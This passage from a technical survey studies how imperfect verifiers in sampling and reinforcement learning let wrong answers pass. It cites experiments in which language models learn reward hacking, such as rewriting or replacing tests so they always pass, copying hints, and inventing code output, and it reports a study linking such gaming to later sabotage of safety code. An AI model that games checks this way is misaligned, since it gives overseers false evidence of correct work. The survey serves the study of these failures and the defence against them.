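Real verifiers also reject some correct answers. If a verifier accepts only a fraction a of correct answers, ac replaces c in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. These false rejections are most harmful when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, filtering a single attempt per issue through an AI verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

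### Why accuracy levels off across many problems

Problems differ in difficulty, and the verifier usually accepts an answer to an easy problem within a few attempts. The problems that remain are mostly hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. Answers accepted late are therefore more often wrong, even though the chance that an accepted answer to a given problem is wrong doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it.

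Suppose a developer has 100 problems, half with c = 0.5 and half with c = 0.001, and f is 0.05 for all of them. The last column shows the results with a verifier that makes no false accepts.

| n | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 3.7 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 11.5 | 47.1 |
| 20 | 48.3 | 34.2 | 51.0 |
| 100 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
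| 1,000 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 81.6 |

Going from 4 attempts to 20 adds about 3 correct answers and 23 wrong ones. After 100 attempts, nearly every problem has an accepted answer, so further sampling changes little. With the perfect verifier, a hard problem has no accepted answer until the policy solves it.

At small n, the two verifiers give similar results. Iyengar shows that false accepts can lower accuracy by at most n times the average f, because they matter only if the verifier accepts at least one wrong sample. If f averages 0.0001, false accepts lower accuracy by at most one percentage point at 100 attempts.

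Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed the rise in false accepts directly in mathematical reasoning. They grouped problems by how many attempts the policy needed before the verifier accepted an answer, and had human experts check a random sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% to be false accepts when the policy had needed two attempts, 35% at three to four, and 49% at five to eight. Two AI judges found the same trend but much lower rates, 24.4% and 12.6% in the last group. Rao, Yu and colleagues were particularly concerned about solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

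### When wrong answers have a cost

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But code with a hidden bug can be worse than no code. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost L, and no answer count as zero. One more attempt at an unsolved problem is then worth, on average,

c − L(1 − c)f.

An attempt has positive value if more than L/(1 + L) of accepted answers are correct, which is 50% for L = 1 and 80% for L = 4. On a single problem, every attempt has the same value, so the developer should either continue until the verifier accepts an answer or not start.

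With a mixture of problems, the best n can be finite. In the example above with L = 1, the fourth attempt gains 2.5 points on the easy problems still open and loses 2.1 on the hard ones. The fifth gains 1.2 and loses 2.0, so the best n is four. More generally, if the easy problems are worth attempting, the best n is finite whenever the problems that stay open longest have a correct share below L/(1 + L). The developer can't skip those problems, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

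### The evidence from coding benchmarks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on two programming benchmarks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the standard of correctness. After exclusions, 150 HumanEval+ problems and 321 MBPP+ problems remained. They collected at least 200 samples per model and problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

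The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. Several weak models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited samples, because their accepted solutions were correct less often than that. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of accepted solutions were correct.

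Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false accept a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. The best number varied considerably at lower penalties. With more attempts, false accepts became much more common for Llama 3.1 70B but increased only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

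They also describe a simple model with two levels of difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of problems count as easy, with c = 0.87, and the rest as hard, with c = 0.13, while f is 0.25. With these values, the best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2. Above a penalty of about 5, it is better not to use Llama at all.

The measured gap is accurate only if the larger test suites are correct. Stroebl and colleagues argue that any error in these suites would make the true gap larger than measured, but this is true only if the suites miss bugs. If they reject correct code, as in the MBPP example from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the true gap is smaller. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ problems on which the larger suite rejected every solution that passed the original tests, but this doesn't remove problems where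 it rejects only some correct solutions.

### Why f has to be measured again for each model

A stronger model usually has a larger share of correct answers among those accepted, but its wrong answers also pass the tests more often. Iyengar reanalysed the data from Stroebl and colleagues and found that f on HumanEval+ ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between f and accuracy on a single attempt was 0.97. Suppose a weak model has c = 0.1 and f = 0.015, and a strong one has c = 0.9 and f = 0.31. Then 97% of the strong model's accepted answers are correct despite its higher f, compared with 88% of the weak model's. But a developer who used the weak model's f to predict the strong model's would underestimate it by a factor of about 20.

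Adjusting the threshold can remove this effect for a verifier that gives scores, but a test suite has no threshold to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

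Asking an AI judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always help either. It makes accepted answers more reliable only if it lowers f relative to the acceptance rate for correct answers. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, which contains mathematics problems, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers there passed at least six of the eight judges, so repeated calls mostly confirmed the mistake.

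### A graded verifier with a real peak

With a graded score, accuracy can level off or even fall as more solutions are sampled. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found such a fall on GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their verifier is a language model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so it works more like a reward model than a pass-or-fail test. To train it, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by whether its final answer was right.

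With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on the test problems improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. They usually used 100 samples, which gave most of the benefit. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy further. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

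Under accept/reject, a correct answer that the developer has already accepted is safe from later samples. Under a graded score, a wrong answer with a higher score can still replace it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, the highest of n scores grows roughly like μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Wrong answers with a lower mean but a larger spread therefore overtake correct ones eventually, at roughly

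n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where the subscripts stand for correct and wrong.

The formula gives only a rough scale, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half of all samples are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula gives n = 259, but in a direct calculation, accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 15 and doesn't return to its initial 50% until n is in the thousands.

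Selecting answers by a graded score can also work better than accepting or rejecting each one. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, was 86–93% accurate on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for acceptance by AI judges. On GPQA, the same method was about 43% accurate, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. At large n, accuracy depends on how reliable the very highest scores are.

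### Measuring false accepts before training

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes *fuzzing* a verifier before any policy trains against it. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many faulty inputs to see which ones get through. The procedure starts from tasks with known answers, generates outputs with particular kinds of mistake, and runs each one through both the verifier and a stricter reference version. If only the verifier being tested accepts an output, it probably has a defect.

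Ray tested three kinds of verifier, each with common programming errors deliberately added. The rates are averages over ten runs.

| Verifier | Typical defects | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | reads the wrong number as the final answer; allows too much numerical error | 83.2% |
| Structured commands to other software | checks that required fields exist but not what they contain | 86.9% |
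| Code | runs only the visible tests; treats printed text as a result | 55.7% |

The stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong outputs, as expected, because their rules target these defects. When the checks were added to the mathematics verifier one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut its false accepts from 83.3% to 23.3%, and checking for contradictory answers did not reduce them further.

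Ray also tested existing open-source tools. The answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All 10 contained the expected value but didn't give it as a final answer in the required form. Whether that is a defect depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct outputs. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it checks content.

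The percentages from fuzzing can't be used as f in the formulas above, because they depend on which mistakes the fuzzer generates and how often. To estimate f for a particular policy, a developer has to collect that policy's own wrong answers and count how many the verifier accepts. Hard problems require large samples. If a verifier rejects all of N randomly sampled wrong answers, f could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, or 5% for N = 60. On a problem with c = 0.001, f must be below about 0.00011 for 90% of accepted answers to be correct. Confirming that would take about 27,000 wrong answers to the problem, all of them rejected.

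## How reinforcement learning amplifies a verifier's errors

Resampling leaves the policy unchanged, so f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is the same on every attempt. Reinforcement learning makes accepted outputs more probable, including the wrong ones, so f can rise during training. How much harm this does depends on whether correct outputs become more probable at the same rate.

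### The ideal case

Training with a KL penalty ideally produces exponential tilting. A verifier scores accepted outputs 1 and rejected ones 0, so tilting multiplies the odds of every accepted output against every rejected one by e^β. For a given prompt, each accepted output's probability therefore rises by the same factor, so the ratio of gamed to correct outputs stays fixed. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as the baseline for its experiments.

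Suppose the initial policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and games the verifier 2% of the time. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

| β | Correct | Gamed | Rejected | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 8% | 15% | 34% |
| 5 | 89% | 9% | 2% | 79% |
| no penalty | 91% | 9% | 0% | 100% |

Gaming rises more than fourfold, but accuracy rises by the same factor. By the end, the verifier accepts every wrong answer the policy still gives. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer would produce the same results as the last row, since 20/22 is 91%.

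The exception is a prompt that the policy never answers correctly. If the policy games the verifier in 1% of its attempts and fails in the rest, tilting raises gaming to 60% at β = 5 and to 100% without a penalty. With a perfect verifier, the policy would have learned nothing from this prompt, because training can't amplify a solution that the policy never samples, as *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) points out.

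Such prompts distort averages. Across the two example prompts combined, correct answers rise from 10% to 45% and gamed ones from 1.5% to 55%. The gamed share of accepted answers therefore rises from 13% to 55%, even though the ratio of gamed to correct answers didn't change on either prompt. To avoid this distortion, Li and colleagues calculate the gamed share for each prompt before averaging.

Ideal training can't lower accuracy on any prompt if the verifier accepts all correct answers. If accuracy falls, either the training wasn't ideal or the verifier rejected some correct answers.

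### What breaks the fixed ratio

Real training approaches the ideal policy through a series of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty. Even on a single prompt, these steps favour whichever accepted output is already more common. If each output has its own adjustable parameter, the logarithm of the ratio between two accepted outputs with probabilities π₁ and π₂ changes at a rate proportional to

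(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts an output. A single correct answer with a probability of 20% therefore pulls ahead of a gamed one with 2%. But if the 20% is spread evenly over 40 different correct answers, each has only 0.5%, and the gamed answer pulls ahead of all of them.

When the policy learns from small groups of samples, chance affects whether it learns correct or gamed responses. Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 1% of responses to a hard prompt are correct and 1% are gamed, about 85% of groups of eight contain neither, so all their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. The first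 response the verifier accepts is as likely to be gamed as correct. If it is the only accepted response in its group, its normalized reward is 2.6, compared with 1 when half the group is accepted. If that response happens to be gamed, it can therefore gain an early lead over the correct one, which later steps extend.

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on one prompt changes its answers to others. If the verifier wrongly accepts the same shortcut on every prompt, training on each prompt reinforces that shortcut for all of them. Correct solutions reinforce one another less because they usually differ from prompt to prompt.

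### Errors that many prompts share

Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing on a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The 64 prompts were the multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The policy, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer.

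The *universality* of an error is the fraction of prompts for which a verifier accepts the same wrong string. At 1/64, every prompt has its own wrong string, and at 1, all prompts share one. Both verifiers accept exactly one wrong string per prompt, so an audit that counts accepted errors would rate them equally.

The initial policy was right 44% of the time, and its gamed share was about 13%. Li and colleagues trained it for 400 steps with ten random seeds. They used exact gradients with two optimizers, Adam (which adapts the step size for each parameter) and plain gradient descent (SGD). They also ran GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows the average change in the gamed share, in percentage points. It omits the largest learning rate for Adam and for SGD, where training diverged.

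| Training | Learning rate | Each prompt has its own error | All prompts share one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −10 | −5 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −10 | −3 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −10 | +62 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −8 | +87 |
| SGD | 0.3 | −8 | +87 |
| SGD | 1 | +15 | +77 |

In every row, gaming ended higher when all prompts shared the error than when the errors were separate. In both cases, gaming fell below its starting level with small steps and rose above it with large ones.

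The main comparison used the smallest learning rate whose final verifier reward was close to the highest, because a developer could choose this rate without knowing the correct answers. With Adam, accuracy ended at 97% for separate errors and 84% for a shared error. But the final gamed share in the ten shared-error runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting level.

Whether training makes a wrong string more common depends on how many prompts the verifier accepts it on and on their pass rate, V. Where the verifier accepts the string, training pushes its probability up in proportion to 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, the string earns less than the average reward, so training pushes its probability down in proportion to V. Suppose the model produces the string equally often on 64 prompts, which influence each other equally and each have a pass rate of 50%. If the verifier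 accepts the string on 16 prompts, the upward push is 16 × 0.5 = 8 and the downward push is 48 × 0.5 = 24, so the string becomes rarer. If it accepts the string on 48, the two pushes are swapped and the string becomes more common. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, the upward push from those 48 prompts is only 4.8 and the downward push from the other 16 is 14.4, so training starts to make the string rarer again.

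In this simple case, an error spreads as long as its universality exceeds the pass rate. In a real model, prompts get more weight if they produce the string more often or if their gradients point in similar directions. Li and colleagues compared a version of the rule that includes these weights with the exact effect of sharing. This version predicted the right direction for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts, and the effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

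To check that sharing a model across prompts caused the pattern, the researchers trained a separate copy of the transformer on each prompt. Each time the number of prompts with the same error doubled, the gamed share rose by 2.1 points with a shared model and by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points with separate copies. Even when all prompts had the same error, the separate copies reached 96% accuracy.

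A strong KL penalty restored the fixed ratio, as the theory predicts. With separate errors, training without a penalty had reduced gaming, but the penalty prevented this, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

### Two patches of equal size

These results suggest that a developer who can fix only some of a verifier's errors should start with those that let the same wrong answer pass on many prompts. Li and colleagues tested this with a policy that could produce two wrong answers to each prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One patch made the verifier reject the common answer, and the other made it reject all the specific ones. Each patch removed 64 pairs of prompt and wrong answer that the verifier had accepted.

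At the learning rate chosen by the rule above, accuracy reached 98.7% after removing the common error and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At three times that learning rate, the gap between the two grew to 38 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's reward was at least 97.3% in all these conditions, so a developer who tracked only the reward wouldn't have noticed the problem.

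Sharing parameters across prompts explains only part of the gap. A control policy with separate parameters for each prompt still showed a gap of 6 points, because the initial policy produced one kind of error more often than the other. Subtracting those 6 points leaves a gap of 32 points at the higher learning rate and 2 points at the lower one, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance.

The researchers used a tiny policy and planted the errors in its initial training. They hypothesize that universality holds for language models, but know of no estimate of it for the verifiers in earlier studies.

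### When accuracy falls as reward rises

A gamed share can grow without reducing accuracy, as in the example with two prompts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accuracy does fall. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training against a verifier.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and define three quantities:

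- *Acceptance*, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts a response.
- The *gamed share*, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Moya and colleagues calculate it over all prompts together.
- *Correctness* is the probability that a response is correct, which equals p(1 − q).

If p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change, correctness changes at the rate (1 − q)p′ − pq′. Proposition 3.1 states that a training run with infinitely small steps contains a period in which acceptance rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

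pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards gaming, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are gamed, so 42% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 70% and the gamed share to 35%, correctness rises to 45.5%. If the gamed share rises to 45% instead, correctness falls to 38.5%.

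In a small simulated problem, correctness rose throughout when the initial gamed share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on the task of replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

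Each run consisted of 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty and used only 320 responses. On average over five seeds, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The gamed share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Each measure moved in the same direction in all five runs, and a second initial mixture gave similar results.

Ideal training would have increased correctness here, so the fixed ratio didn't hold. One likely reason is that copying works on every prompt, while the correct replacements vary from prompt to prompt. Another is that copying was already more common than solving the task, at 39.1% against 30.5%. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't show how quickly a policy would find such a shortcut on its own, since the model had already learned to copy.

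Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect this problem from the training record alone, even with access to every response, reward and gradient, because the record would look the same if all accepted responses were correct. Checking some accepted responses for correctness provides the missing information. When the researchers audited a random quarter of them, about 72 per run, and trained the policy away from the errors they found, correctness reached about 95%.

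### Random errors

Other experiments suggest that training tolerates a lot of verifier error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP programming problems. Each time a prompt came up, they reversed the test results for its whole group of responses with a set probability. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantial at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

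Reversing all results in a group reverses the direction of its update. If this happens with probability 0.2, 80% of updates point the right way and 20% the wrong way, so on average 60% of the signal remains.

Under ideal training, random verifier errors need not reduce final accuracy. Suppose the verifier accepts each correct answer with probability a and each wrong answer with probability f, independently on every attempt. The average rewards are then a and f, so tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(β(a − f)). If the difference a − f, called *Youden's index*, is positive, accuracy approaches 100% as the penalty weakens. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a simplified model of GRPO, in which random errors slow training while the index is positive but change the final result only if it is zero or negative.

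The independence assumption is essential because a policy can learn to repeat a wrong answer that always passes. In the first example, the verifier accepted all correct answers and 2.5% of wrong ones, so its Youden's index was 0.975. If it had accepted wrong answers at random, accuracy would have approached 100%. But it accepted the same wrong answers every time. The index for any one of those answers is zero, which is why ideal training stopped at 91%.

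Plesner and colleagues state that their random corruption doesn't represent persistent blind spots. They also tried using AI judges, whose errors can depend on the code, to predict the test results. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both accuracy and the kinds of error they made.

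### Systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared *random* verifier errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, with *systematic* errors, which depend on the prompt and the content of the output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

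| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| random errors | delay, with a similar final level |
| rejects correct answers in a common format | delay |
| rejects correct answers in English | longer delay |
| accepts answers close to the right number | plateau at a lower level |
| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | plateau at a lower level |
| accepts anything containing "python" | collapse to almost zero |

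Wrongly rejecting answers did little lasting damage because the policy could avoid whatever triggered the rejections. For instance, when the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. With a verifier that allowed approximate answers, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. Almost every response then got the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

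The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The policy that learned to say "Certainly" usually still did the arithmetic, while the one that learned to say "python" wrote code and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average a perfect verifier scores the responses containing a trigger. In further runs with three-word triggers, common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually led to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear because they seldom occurred in correct answers.

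The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided verifier pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

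Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly removed the plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

The distinction between random and systematic errors explains much of the disagreement, but some systematic errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests and once with much larger test suites. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. Even so, after 400 steps, the model trained on the larger suites scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks, and training on the original tests was unlikely to have lowered the score by more than 0.75 points. Gaming didn't increase during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output.

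Li and colleagues suggest that low universality could explain this, because each gap in these tests applies to only one task, whereas a trigger word works on every prompt. However, separate errors usually became rarer in their own experiments, while in Zhang's main experiment they stayed equally common. Li and colleagues propose using Zhang's published outputs to measure how widely the model repeats, across tasks, the errors that the verifier accepted.

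## Measured rates of gaming over training

Gaming took over almost completely in some of the experiments above and never grew in others. These results are hard to compare because studies measure different things. Some report the share of outputs that exploit the verifier, some report the share of training runs in which such outputs became common, and others report only the average true reward.

### Labelling an output as gamed

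The usual way to detect gaming is to check each output twice, once with the verifier that gives the reward and once with a measure that the policy can't influence. An output that passes the first check and fails the second may be gamed. Moya and colleagues proved that gaming can't be detected from the training record alone, so the second check is essential.

Whether a mismatch proves gaming depends on the task. In *Countdown-Code*, the policy must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression into a program file and can also edit the test. The original test is exact, so a wrong answer can pass only if the policy has altered the test or the problem. Every mismatch is therefore gaming and can be counted without a judge.

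In ordinary programming tasks, a mismatch between the proxy and true scores may be just a bug. For HumanEval, *Countdown-Code* therefore used a language model to look for solutions written only to fit the visible tests. The model's labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the gaming rates on HumanEval include labelling errors that the arithmetic task avoids.

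In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) label gaming in answers to logic puzzles without using a judge. The policy reads descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier only checks that the rule gives the right direction for the trains described, so a policy can pass by listing the answer for each train. To detect this, the researchers rename all the trains and cars and check the same output again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails.

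A policy can also try to game the verifier and fail. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) count such attempts separately. Their policy solves programming problems from LeetCode, a website for interview practice, and can replace the checker with one of its own. The last column below shows an invented batch of 100 outputs.

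| Label | What the output does | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed | replaces the checker and passes only its own version | 30 |
| Attempted | replaces the checker but fails even its own version | 20 |
| Correct, with an attempt | replaces the checker but also solves the problem | 10 |
| Correct | solves the problem and leaves the checker alone | 15 |
| Incorrect | fails and leaves the checker alone | 25 |

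In this batch, 30% of all outputs are gamed, 55% of the accepted ones are gamed (30 of 55), and 60% interfere with the checker. Wong and colleagues also label a whole run as gaming when its gamed outputs outnumber its correct ones. This run would count, with 30 gamed outputs and 25 correct ones.

On HumanEval, *Countdown-Code* calculates the gaming rate as a share of accepted outputs. Dividing by all outputs would give a model that failed every visible test a gaming rate of zero, even though it had no accepted outputs that could count as gamed. But Moya and colleagues point out that the share of accepted outputs that are gamed can fall even as gaming becomes more common. If acceptance rises from 20% to 80% and the gamed share of accepted outputs falls from 50% to 25%, gamed outputs rise from 10% to 20% of the total.

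The sampling method also affects the measured rate. One trained model in *Countdown-Code* gamed the test 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable next token, and 85.0% of the time with ordinary random sampling.

The onset of gaming depends on what gaming rate is used as the threshold. If the odds of gaming start at about 1 in 1,000 and grow by a factor of 2.7 every ten steps, the gaming rate passes 1% at step 23, 10% at step 47 and 50% at step 69. Most of the onsets below are approximate and have no stated threshold, so small differences between studies mean little.

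### Failure, retreat and return

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose models from before reinforcement learning against verifiers became routine, so that any gaming would come from the experiment's training. The models could rewrite the tests, but no prompt suggested it. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 16 outputs for each of 16 problems.

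Training went through three phases, with both models and all five random seeds:

1. Until about step 10, many outputs rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The policy wrote realistic tests that its own solutions didn't pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that always passed. Successful gaming soon dominated.

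The rewards explain much of this pattern. A failed attempt at gaming earns 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, and a successful one earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Training therefore tends to favour whichever approach succeeds more often. When the researchers trained the models without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini ended up solving 15.2% of new LeetCode problems and Llama 6.8%. At those rates, gaming would earn a higher average reward than honest attempts once it succeeded more than about 15% of the time for Phi-4-mini or 7% for Llama.

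Wu and Tang tested this explanation in two ways. They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never reached the third phase, while Llama solved fewer of them and still returned to gaming. They then limited how many correct outputs per step could contribute to learning, with limits from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made successful gaming start earlier.

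They also suggest that the honest phase taught the policy what a passing output looks like, which made its later gaming more effective. Neither test examines this, and the policy may instead have sampled a better method by chance.

When given access to the tests on new problems after training, Phi-4-mini gamed them 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%, compared with 2.5% and 1.9% for the same models after honest training. Without access, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, much worse than their honestly trained counterparts. Two Qwen3 models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, gamed the tests 79.0% and 75.2% of the time in the same setting.

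### A small share of gamed demonstrations

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a policy on solutions written by a stronger model. *Countdown-Code* measures what happens when a few of those solutions are gamed. The researchers first trained eight models on the arithmetic task without demonstrations. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the test, and the other six got better at the task itself.

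The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of them, or roughly 190, were gamed.

After fine-tuning on this set, the previously honest models still almost never gamed the test. But during reinforcement learning, the gaming rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to climb within 100 steps and peaked between 80% and 90%. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the roughly 190 gamed solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its gaming rate stayed near zero throughout, so the earlier rise had depended on those solutions.

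In a second experiment, each of three smaller models learned from 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. Gaming started later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached a gaming rate of about 80% with all three shares. When 5% of the demonstrations were gamed, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached 45% to 52% with the higher shares.

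For Llama-3.2-3B, 100 gamed demonstrations among 2,000 did far more damage than 190 among 15,599. The share of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number, although the larger set also contained many more honest ones. Honest examples may also have reduced gaming by Qwen2.5-3B, which gamed the test about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning without demonstrations, but only 19% of the time after learning from a set with 5% gamed ones.

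The demonstrations also affected how the models gamed the test. Qwen2.5-7B copied its demonstrations and altered the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered gaming by itself, altered the problem. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), by another group, used the same environment with a set of demonstrations in which 10% were gamed, and the policy again quickly learned to exploit the test.

Similar tampering occurs in the coding environments that companies use to train their products. According to *Countdown-Code*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models that had learned to game coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Wong and colleagues group that work with studies that first primed the model to game, for example through prompting or fine-tuning. When a model has been primed, the time until gaming begins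 shows how fast training amplifies a known exploit, but not how long a model takes to discover one.

### A flaw found late

In the logic puzzles, the policy took much longer to find the flaw. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps each, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that used renamed trains. Throughout training, they scored the outputs with both verifiers on a scale up to 10.

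With the original verifier, the original score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the other levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points and still growing. If every output earned either 0 or 10, a gap of 3.5 points would mean that 35% of outputs were gamed. The gap stayed near zero in the run with renamed trains. There was only one run per verifier, so gaming might start much earlier or later with another seed.

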